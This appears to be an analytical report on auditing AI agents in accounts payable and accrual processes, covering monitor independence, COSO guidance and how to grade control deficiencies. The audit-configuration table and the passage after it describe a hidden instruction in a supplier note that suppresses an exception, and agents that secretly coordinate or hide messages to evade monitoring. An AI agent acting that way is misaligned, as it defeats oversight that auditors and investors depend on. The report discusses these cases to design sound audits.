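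It is less clear how much a company gains by choosing a different developer for its second model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average error correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labeling for online retail, found a wider gap, with 0.53 for the same developer and 0.34 for different ones. Its 21 judging setups were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but combining them still worked better than using any single setup.

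In Kohli's test, the nine models' votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators' votes were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. That comparison probably favors people, because human annotators' majority view also defined the right answer.

Majority voting can be less accurate than using the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A company may therefore do better to ask a person when models disagree, as in FEI's version of multi-model validation, than to let the majority decide.

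The manufacturer can measure how often its two agents miss the same errors by giving both the same 400 invoices with known errors. If each agent misses 20 and the misses are independent, both agents should miss about one of the same invoices. If they miss 12 of the same invoices, that is 3% of the total, and the correlation between their misses is about 0.58.

### Three ways to audit a procurement agent

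*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies this reasoning to an audit. Its example is a procurement-controls agent that uses three-way matching to find exceptions and writes them up as draft findings. Ghanem and Al-Bander worked out from the design of each audit which faults it could find, without running the agent or planting faults in it.

One scheme grades an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an impressive auditor can't make up for a model shared with the agent.

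In configuration A, the agent writes a monthly statement about its own exceptions. In configuration B, the internal audit team has a second agent redo the matching from the provider's logs, using the same model family and connections to company systems. In configuration C, an outside firm redoes the matching from tamper-resistant logs, using another vendor's model and a set of fixed rules.

| Fault | A: self-reporting | B: internal audit, same model family | C: outside firm, different model and fixed rules |
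|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in a supplier's note suppresses an exception | Can't detect it | May detect it, but tends to miss what the first agent missed | May detect it, with nearly independent misses |
| A duplicate invoice has altered payee details | Detects it only if the agent does | May detect it, but tends to miss what the first agent missed | Detects it |
| An operator alters the exception log afterward | Can't detect it | Can't detect it | Detects it |
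| The agent and the auditing agent secretly coordinate to suppress a finding | Doesn't arise, because there is only one agent | Can't detect it | Removes the shared components they could use, though other channels may remain |

Configurations A and B both get an overall grade of 0, although B has a real audit team. B's second agent would probably respond to the hidden instruction the same way the first did. It also can't discover that someone rewrote the log, because the log is its evidence. Configuration C gets only a 2 because the company being audited still pays the firm.

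Two invoice agents might coordinate secretly, though this may seem far-fetched. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists as a possible failure agents that evade monitoring by hiding messages in their output.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also work through the case numerically, using values they chose rather than measured. They calculate that a second agent from the same model family would catch 9.9% of the faults the first missed. They assume an internal team reports 60% of what it catches, so configuration B reports 5.9% of the hidden instructions and duplicate invoices, and none of the other two faults. Configuration C reports at least 77.3% of each type of fault.

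These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. With other values Ghanem and Al-Bander tried, B's result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%, and C's worst result fell to 45.8%. The calculation also leaves out anything the human auditors find through their own tests, so 5.9% isn't an estimate of what an internal audit department would find.

In the same calculation, an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family reports only 8.9% of the hidden instructions, while an internal team with a different model, fixed rules and tamper-resistant logs reports 51.6%. Hiring an outside firm may therefore add little if it uses the same model family, although this result also depends on the chosen values.

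A company may not know whether two products share a model, since vendors with different brand names can build on the same one. If a vendor won't disclose its model, Ghanem and Al-Bander cap the audit's grade for shared components at 1. The manufacturer should ask both vendors which model they use before it buys a monitoring tool to check its payables agent.

### COSO's view of principle 16

Principle 16 covers monitoring, which a company can do continuously, through separate evaluations, or both. For generative AI, COSO wants companies to continuously track indicators such as accuracy, response time, the number of exceptions, and precision and recall. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of all errors that the monitor flags. If 100 invoices are wrong and the monitor raises 80 alerts, of which 40 are correct, its precision is 50% and its recall is 40%.

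The manufacturer can measure precision from the alerts, because somebody investigates each one, but not recall, because nobody investigates the 60 wrong invoices that raised no alert. A dashboard could show high precision for months while both agents missed the same errors.

COSO accepts that continuous monitoring alone may not reveal a gradual loss of accuracy. It suggests separate evaluations, including tests of the model on historical and hypothetical data, independent challenge sessions, and reviews of how well people operate the controls. Planting known errors among the test cases would let the manufacturer measure recall.

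COSO also warns that "monitoring systems themselves need monitoring". In one of its examples, an AI system failed to find duplicate supplier records when new suppliers' records used a local currency format. The system's owner fixed this by converting the currency fields to a standard format first. COSO recommends requiring two people to approve changes to a monitor's detection logic, and setting expiry dates on rules that suppress alerts. Without an expiry date, an exception made for one busy December could stay in force for years.

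Despite these warnings, COSO says that generative AI can help govern generative AI, and gives multi-model validation as its main example. That works only if the models are independent, but COSO doesn't say how a company should establish their independence. COSO also allows comparison with a fixed algorithm, whose independence from the agent is easier to show.

### Full coverage and speed against shared blind spots

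The case for AI monitoring is strong even when the two agents' misses overlap. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, the checking agent catches 38 of the 100 wrong invoices that the payables agent misses in a year. A person who reviews a random 3% of all invoices would see about three of them. The checking agent can also check an invoice within minutes, in time to stop the payment, while a quarterly sample may find the problem after the company has paid.

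The argument against relying on it is that the other 62 invoices have something in common that makes both agents miss them. A fraudster who finds out what it is can send more invoices like them, and the past miss rate may then be a poor guide to future losses.

The person's 3% sample will catch few of the 62 errors the agents miss, but it has about an 85% chance of including at least one. If the person recognizes it as wrong, the company can look for others of the same kind.

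False alarms also limit the benefit of full coverage. If the manufacturer receives 118,000 correct invoices a year and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of them, it raises 2,360 false alarms. Clearing them takes about 393 hours at ten minutes each. A monitor could catch every error by flagging every invoice, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to report the false-alarm rate along with the detection rate if they know how well their tools perform.

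The manufacturer also must not count the monitor's benefit twice. Suzuki (2026) argues in *When Monitoring Becomes Control* that continuous monitoring can change the controls it observes. If alerts stop bad invoices before payment, the monitor has become part of the payables control. The manufacturer can then rate that control as stronger, but it can't also treat the monitor as a separate check on it. It needs other evidence that the payables agent and the monitor are effective together.

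### What independence costs

The manufacturer can make its checks more independent in several ways.

| Source | What it adds | What it can still miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | Some different mistakes | Cases that mislead both models | Another contract and set of tests, and more disagreements to settle |
| Fixed rules | The same result for the same data, with no language model to mislead | Anything nobody wrote a rule for, and false data | Writing the rules and keeping them current |
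| Outside data, such as bank or carrier records | Facts the agent can't alter | Whether the company should have bought the goods | Fees, connections to other systems, and waiting for replies |
| Human samples | Knowledge and judgment from outside the model | Most individual errors, because the sample is small | About 20 hours for 300 invoices at four minutes each |

The model whose errors are most independent may be a weaker one. The small open-weight models that Hossain and colleagues tested were wrong on about 34% of the pairs, compared with 8% for the three strong models. But the error correlation between open-weight models and leading commercial ones averaged only 0.07. Using these figures in a version of the formula for unequal error rates, we can estimate that a strong model and a weak one are both wrong on about 3.6% of cases, compared with about 4.8% for two strong models.

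The weak model is therefore a slightly better check on the strong model, but it creates much more work for human reviewers. It disagrees with the strong model on about 35% of cases, while two strong models disagree on about 6%. If those rates held for 10,000 invoices and a person spent ten minutes on each disagreement, the weak model would create about 580 hours of work, compared with about 110 for a second strong model. A better open-weight model would cause fewer disagreements, but its errors might overlap more with the strong model's, since Kim and colleagues found more overlap between the errors of accurate models.

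Fixed rules are probably the best value for checks that the company can state exactly. But *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) warns that an agent that falsifies the information it passes to a rule gets a "deterministic and false verdict". It recommends that the rule's software collect the facts that determine the verdict itself or get them from a component other than the agent. At the manufacturer, the rule should read the received quantity from the warehouse system, not from the payables agent's summary.

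The people who write the rules and the people who write the prompts can also make the same mistake. If both groups misunderstand a supplier's discount, the rule and the agent will both use the same wrong price. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which people independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than expected by chance.

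Outside data can settle such questions when another party has the relevant fact. A carrier's record can show that a truck delivered 90 valves instead of 100, whatever the agents concluded. Getting outside data for every $50 invoice would cost more than most errors, so the manufacturer might use it only for large deliveries and new bank accounts, and apply fixed rules to the rest.

Human reviewers should draw part of their sample from invoices that both agents passed, because an error that neither agent flagged won't appear in the alerts. A busy finance department will be tempted to review only the alerts, since doing so finds more errors per hour of work.

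## How severe a control failure is an agent's missed accrual

When a reviewer finds an error that every other check has missed, the company has to correct the entry and decide how severe the control failure was. Correcting a $40,000 entry takes a minute, but if the failure behind it is a material weakness, the company has to tell investors that its internal control over financial reporting is ineffective.

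COSO's 2026 guidance includes a case that sounds minor, called "The Vanishing Accrual". An accounting team used generative AI to accrue expenses (record costs the company had incurred but not yet paid or been billed for) automatically from past invoice patterns. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model missed the change and didn't record the monthly expense. The team noticed during its month-end variance analysis, a check for figures that differ from what the company expected. The close took longer, and the omission contributed to an adjustment the next month. COSO doesn't say how much money was involved or how severe the deficiency was.

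### From a deviation to a deficiency

Under paragraph .48 of AS 2201, an auditor who finds a deviation must consider how it affects the control's risk, the evidence needed and whether the control is effective. One deviation doesn't necessarily make a control ineffective, because internal control provides only reasonable assurance. If a careful clerk forgets one accrual in a year, the company may have a deviation but no deficiency.

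Under the PCAOB's definition, a control is deficient if it doesn't allow managers or employees doing their normal work to prevent or detect misstatements in time. An agent is neither, but the definition still works if we apply it to the employees who use the agent to prepare the accruals.

A control can be deficient in its design or its operation. The missed accrual looks like a design deficiency, because the company built the process to follow past invoices, which can't show that a supplier is about to bill differently. The process could fail again the next time a supplier changes its billing. If the company had designed the process to spot such changes and it missed this one, the deficiency would be in its operation, and the company would need to find out how often the process misses them.

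### What determines the grade

Under paragraph .63, severity depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a misstatement, and on how large that misstatement could be. A "reasonable possibility" covers both reasonably possible and probable events, so the failure doesn't have to be likely. The auditor doesn't have to estimate the likelihood as a percentage.

Severity doesn't depend on whether a misstatement has occurred. CFO Dive (2026) reports that the technology company Kyndryl disclosed material weaknesses after reviewing its cash management practices, although it hadn't restated any accounts. Similarly, a company whose agent posted every invoice correctly for a year could still have a material weakness if nothing would have caught a material error.

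The auditor judges the possible size of a misstatement by looking at the amounts and transactions exposed to the deficiency. The SEC's *The Importance of a Comprehensive Risk Assessment by Auditors and Management* (2023), a statement by its chief accountant, calls this potential misstatement the "could factor". The statement has no legal force, but it relies on the same paragraphs of AS 2201. Under paragraph .67, an account can generally be overstated by no more than its recorded amount, but an understatement can be larger. If the ledger shows $200,000 of accrued expenses, they can be overstated by at most $200,000, but $5 million of other accruals could be missing.

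In its guidance for management, the SEC (2007) defines a compensating control as one that achieves the objective of another control that didn't work properly. It can lower the failure's severity grade only if it is precise enough to catch a misstatement that could be material.

Paragraph .69 lists four indicators of a material weakness:

- fraud by senior management, whatever the amount
- a restatement to correct a material misstatement
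- a material misstatement found by the auditor that the company's own controls would have missed
- ineffective oversight by the audit committee

Finally, under paragraph .70, the auditor must treat the deficiency as an indicator of a material weakness if "prudent officials", judging as they would in their own affairs, might not feel reasonably sure of the company's records because of it. This test still works when an agent performs the control, because it concerns the people relying on the records.

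The grade determines whom the auditor must inform.

| Grade | Meaning | Who has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Control deficiency | A flaw less severe than the two below | Management, in writing; the auditor tells the audit committee that it has informed management |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those overseeing financial reporting | Management and the audit committee, in writing |
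| Material weakness | A reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material misstatement | Management and the audit committee, in writing, and investors through management's report and, where there is an ICFR audit, an adverse opinion |

### Grading the Vanishing Accrual

The accounting team clearly had a control deficiency. The process had already missed one billing change, and other suppliers could also change their billing, so another misstatement was reasonably possible.

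The size of the potential misstatement depends on all the expenses the process accrues, not just those from this supplier. If the process handles only a few small service contracts, missing the accruals for all of them might not matter. If it handles most of the company's expenses, the auditor has to consider how much of the total comes from suppliers that could plausibly change their billing.

The billing calendar also matters, because a material weakness concerns the annual or interim financial statements. Suppose the supplier provides $300,000 of services a month. If it bills $900,000 on March 31 for January through March, and the company records the invoice before closing the quarter, the quarterly total is correct even though the expenses recorded for January and February were each $300,000 too low. But if a bill on January 31 covers November through January, the December 31 accounts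 omit the $600,000 for November and December.

The variance analysis may be a compensating control, since it caught the omission, but one success doesn't show how small an omission it would catch. COSO says the team later added thresholds that trigger an immediate investigation, so the earlier analysis may not have had firm ones. Under paragraph .B9, an auditor can't infer that a control works just because substantive procedures found no misstatements, so the auditor has to test the variance analysis itself.

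Cooley PubCo (2018), a blog on securities law, reports that SEC staff want a compensating control to have the same objective as the deficient one. The accrual process is supposed to make sure all expenses are recorded. A variance analysis serves that objective only for omissions large enough to stand out, so its value as a compensating control depends on its threshold.

The severity also depends on when the agent missed the accrual. The omission contributed to an adjustment in the next month, but COSO doesn't say which month that was. The quarterly accounts could still be right if the company corrected January's expenses in February, but correcting December's in January could leave the annual accounts wrong unless the company moved the cost back into December before publishing them.

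None of the four indicators appears in COSO's account, so I would call this a control deficiency, or a significant deficiency if the process accrues a large share of the company's expenses. It would be a material weakness if a material omission could reasonably have passed the variance analysis and reached the published accounts.

### A hypothetical example with amounts

A hypothetical company, larger than the manufacturer, has materiality of $4 million. Its agent processes 40,000 invoices a quarter, averaging $2,500 each, for a total of $100 million.

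First, suppose the agent makes scattered errors on 1% of the invoices. If it gets the full amount wrong on 400 average invoices, the errors total $1 million. Some may overstate expenses and others understate them, so the net effect could be close to zero. Cooley PubCo reports that offsetting misstatements within a line item may need to be judged by their absolute value, but even $1 million is a quarter of materiality.

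The total from scattered errors is also fairly predictable. If each invoice independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the agent will almost always make between 340 and 460 errors. At the average invoice amount, those errors add up to between $850,000 and $1.15 million.

Suppose the agent instead misreads one billing pattern that covers 6% of the value and leaves those expenses out. The company then understates its expenses by $2 million a month, or $6 million by the end of the quarter. The errors all go in the same direction, so they don't offset one another.

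The company has a monthly review that compares expenses with the budget. The grade depends on the difference that triggers an investigation.

| Error | Potential misstatement per quarter | Review investigates above $1.5 million | Review investigates above $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered, 1% of invoices | $1 million gross | Probably a control deficiency, or acceptable deviations | The same |
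| One misread pattern, 6% of value | $6 million | Caught in the first month; a control deficiency, perhaps a significant one | Not caught; a material weakness |

The agent makes the same mistake in both versions of the second row. A review with the lower threshold reduces a potential material weakness to a less severe deficiency, provided the review works.

Even with the lower threshold, an omission of $1.4 million a month would pass each monthly review but reach $4.2 million by the end of the quarter, which is above materiality. Overspending elsewhere in the same account could also hide the original error. If another cost is $600,000 over budget, the missing $2 million appears as a difference of only $1.4 million. The company should therefore also check the total for the quarter and compare large suppliers individually.

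The budget must also be independent of the agent. If the agent prepares the budget from the same invoices it misread, the expense could be missing from both the budget and the recorded results, and the review would show no difference.

An accuracy rate might not distinguish the two kinds of error. If the misread pattern affects 400 large invoices averaging $15,000, the total is still $6 million, but the agent has processed 99% of invoices correctly, the same as with the scattered errors.

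### One model behind several deficiencies

Companies often use one model for several jobs. Suppose this company's model also records credits owed to customers and estimates the warranty reserve. Tests show that it could miss $1.8 million of supplier expenses, $1.6 million of customer credits and $1.4 million of warranty costs. Each amount is well below $4 million, but together they could overstate profit by $4.8 million.

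Besides grading each deficiency separately, the auditor must consider together any that affect the same account, relevant assertion or component of internal control, because in combination they may be a material weakness (paragraph .65). An assertion is a claim implicit in the accounts, such as that the recorded liabilities are complete. All three errors concern completeness, so the auditor should consider them together even though they affect different accounts.

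The SEC's chief accountant also wants companies and auditors to consider root causes when combining deficiencies, since several small ones may point to a broader problem. Suppose the vendor updated the model and the company used the new version for all three jobs without testing it. The underlying deficiency is then in the company's control over changes, and it affects every other job the model does, including those where nobody has found an error yet.

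KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2025) quotes a filing in which a company used similar reasoning. The company found a material weakness in certain automated controls over tools that brought in data from outside processors. It then concluded that other automated and manual controls that relied on information from the affected systems were also ineffective. The quoted passage doesn't mention AI.

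But errors from the same model may have different causes. The agent might miss supplier expenses because of a badly worded prompt and warranty costs because it can't access the new claims system, in which case fixing the prompt wouldn't help it find the warranty costs. To check, the company could test the agent on each task with a case like the one it got wrong on another, then see whether one correction fixes all the errors. Even if the causes differ, the auditor has to consider whether the deficiencies together could produce a material misstatement.

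### When nobody can repeat the failure

A faulty formula usually gives the same wrong answer when an engineer reruns it. If the accrual agent gets the supplier right on a second attempt, the company still has to explain why the agent got it wrong the first time.

An auditor can grade the deficiency without reproducing the failure, because the grade depends on what could go wrong and what would catch it. But the amount exposed to error is harder to narrow down when the cause is unknown. If the company can show that the agent fails only when suppliers change their billing cycle, it can count only the expenses from those suppliers as exposed. Otherwise, the auditor may reasonably treat everything the agent accrues as exposed.

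For principle 17, on evaluating and communicating deficiencies, COSO expands the usual list of root causes to include configuration errors, retrieval problems, prompt design, poor data, vendor changes and model changes made outside the company's change process. Deloitte also calls for more robust root-cause analysis. To find the root cause, the company needs the inputs, outputs, prompts, sources and model version from the day of the failure, which COSO recommends storing under principle 13.

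With those records, the company can measure how often the failure happens instead of trying to reproduce it once. Suppose the company runs the supplier's history through the agent 200 times with the original settings, and the agent omits the accrual in 6 runs, or 3%. The company then repeats the test, changing one thing at a time. If the rate stays near 3% with a new prompt but rises to 40% without the supplier's latest contract, retrieval is a likely cause. The agent may have failed to find the contract on the day it made the mistake, which the retrieval log could confirm.

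This won't work if the vendor has withdrawn the old model or the company didn't keep the inputs. The company should then record the cause as unknown. Any explanation the agent gave for its failure would be a guess.

A fix is also hard to prove when the failure is rare, because an unrepaired agent that fails in 3% of runs would pass 30 tests in a row about 40% of the time. The company should test other billing changes, such as a switch from quarterly to annual billing, because the fix may work only for the original supplier.

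Adding a control outside the model may be easier. Ordinary code could flag any supplier that normally bills monthly but hasn't sent an invoice for 35 days. The auditor could test that rule without knowing why the model failed. COSO's team similarly added alerts for changes in billing patterns, a controller's review of the accrual logic at each close, and the variance thresholds. COSO also recommends a remediation log with the cause, the correction, and the results of later tests.

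The new controls must operate long enough before year-end for the auditor to test them. A monthly review that starts with October's close covers only October, November and December, and December's close usually takes place in January. AS 2201 doesn't specify how many times a new control must operate, so the company should ask its auditor whether three are enough. If the auditor accepts the repair, a weakness the company found in August need not lead to an adverse opinion at year-end.

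If the problem is in the vendor's system, the company may have no way to assess it. The SEC's 2007 guidance covers outsourced processes where the provider won't give management a report or access, and the company has no compensating controls. Management then has to decide whether the gap is significant enough to make ICFR ineffective, and can't call ICFR effective except for that process. The same reasoning would apply to an accrual agent whose vendor can't explain a failure, so a company that relies on one needs its own checks on the agent's output.

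### Whether tolerance ranges fit the audit standard

Under COSO's reading of principle 17, companies should also evaluate failures such as made-up statements in regulated disclosures, biased outcomes, privacy leaks and vulnerability to hidden instructions. When a deficiency has a material impact, the company should report it to its governance bodies with an action plan and a timeline.

COSO suggests that "the very definition of a 'control failure' may need to evolve" because generative AI is probabilistic. A company would replace a single pass-or-fail measure with acceptable ranges for several measures, including accuracy, security, how well people can explain the outputs and how fast the model changes.

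Auditors already accept some errors. Paragraph .48 allows deviations, and under an earlier wording of the PCAOB's sampling standard, auditors were to consider a "tolerable rate of deviation" when choosing a sample size. The current standard, *AS 2315*, also describes the risk that a sample will make a control look more effective than it is. A company could therefore set a tolerance for its agent's errors without changing the definition of a deficiency.

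But whether an agent stays within the range doesn't determine how severe a deficiency is. In the hypothetical company, a tolerance of 99% accuracy would accept both the scattered errors and the 400 large invoices with the same misread pattern. With the $5 million review, the errors on the large invoices would be a material weakness. Conversely, if accuracy falls to 98% but all the extra errors are on $50 invoices, the agent has missed its target without putting the accounts at much risk.

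Some of COSO's measures have little to do with financial reporting. An agent that leaks customers' addresses may break the law without misstating revenue, and good results on privacy or bias can't make up for unrecorded expenses. A company may want all these measures on one dashboard, but the auditor has to work out which failures could affect the accounts and by how much.

A more useful tolerance would include dollar limits. The hypothetical company could allow scattered errors of up to $1 million a quarter, but require an investigation whenever one cause might account for more than $250,000. It would measure large suppliers and unusual billing arrangements separately. It would also investigate the cause of each error before counting it toward the tolerance, because the agent may have missed other accruals that weren't in the sample.

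COSO is probably right that companies need more than one measure to monitor an agent. For ICFR, however, companies should use these ranges to help decide when to investigate. They must still grade the severity of a failure by the potential misstatement and the controls that would catch it. A prudent official would want to know both before accepting a score of 99%.

### Disclosed weaknesses

A limited web search found no material weakness that a company had attributed to AI. The search didn't cover the full text of SEC filings, so such a weakness may still exist. Li's three scenarios are only potential material weaknesses.

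KPMG studied 3,307 annual reports for year-ends through June 30, 2025, and found that 238 (7%) disclosed at least one material weakness. The five main themes were poor documentation, too few people with accounting expertise, IT and access problems, weak separation of duties or control design, and inadequate disclosure controls. KPMG mentions AI only as a strain on companies, which have to upgrade their systems to support it and find people who understand the controls it needs.

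The study mostly predates the agents discussed here, and its categories could also hide an AI failure. If an agent missed a supplier's expenses and nobody noticed, the company might report an ineffective review of accruals. If somebody changed the agent's prompt without approval, the company might report a weakness in IT general controls. Both descriptions would be accurate, but a search for "AI" wouldn't find them.

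The SEC's 2007 guidance encourages companies to help investors understand the cause of a material weakness and its potential effect. For the missed accrual, a useful disclosure would mention that an AI process failed to recognize a billing change, which other accounts depend on the process, and why the monthly review didn't catch the omission. A company that decides the problem is less severe than a material weakness doesn't have to disclose it in management's annual report on ICFR, but it may still have to defend that decision. Deloitte's *3.6 Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* includes a comment in which SEC staff asked a company to describe in detail how it evaluated a deficiency's severity. A company with the missed accrual could answer such a comment with the total expenses the agent accrues, the largest omission the monthly review could miss, and the results of testing that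 review.
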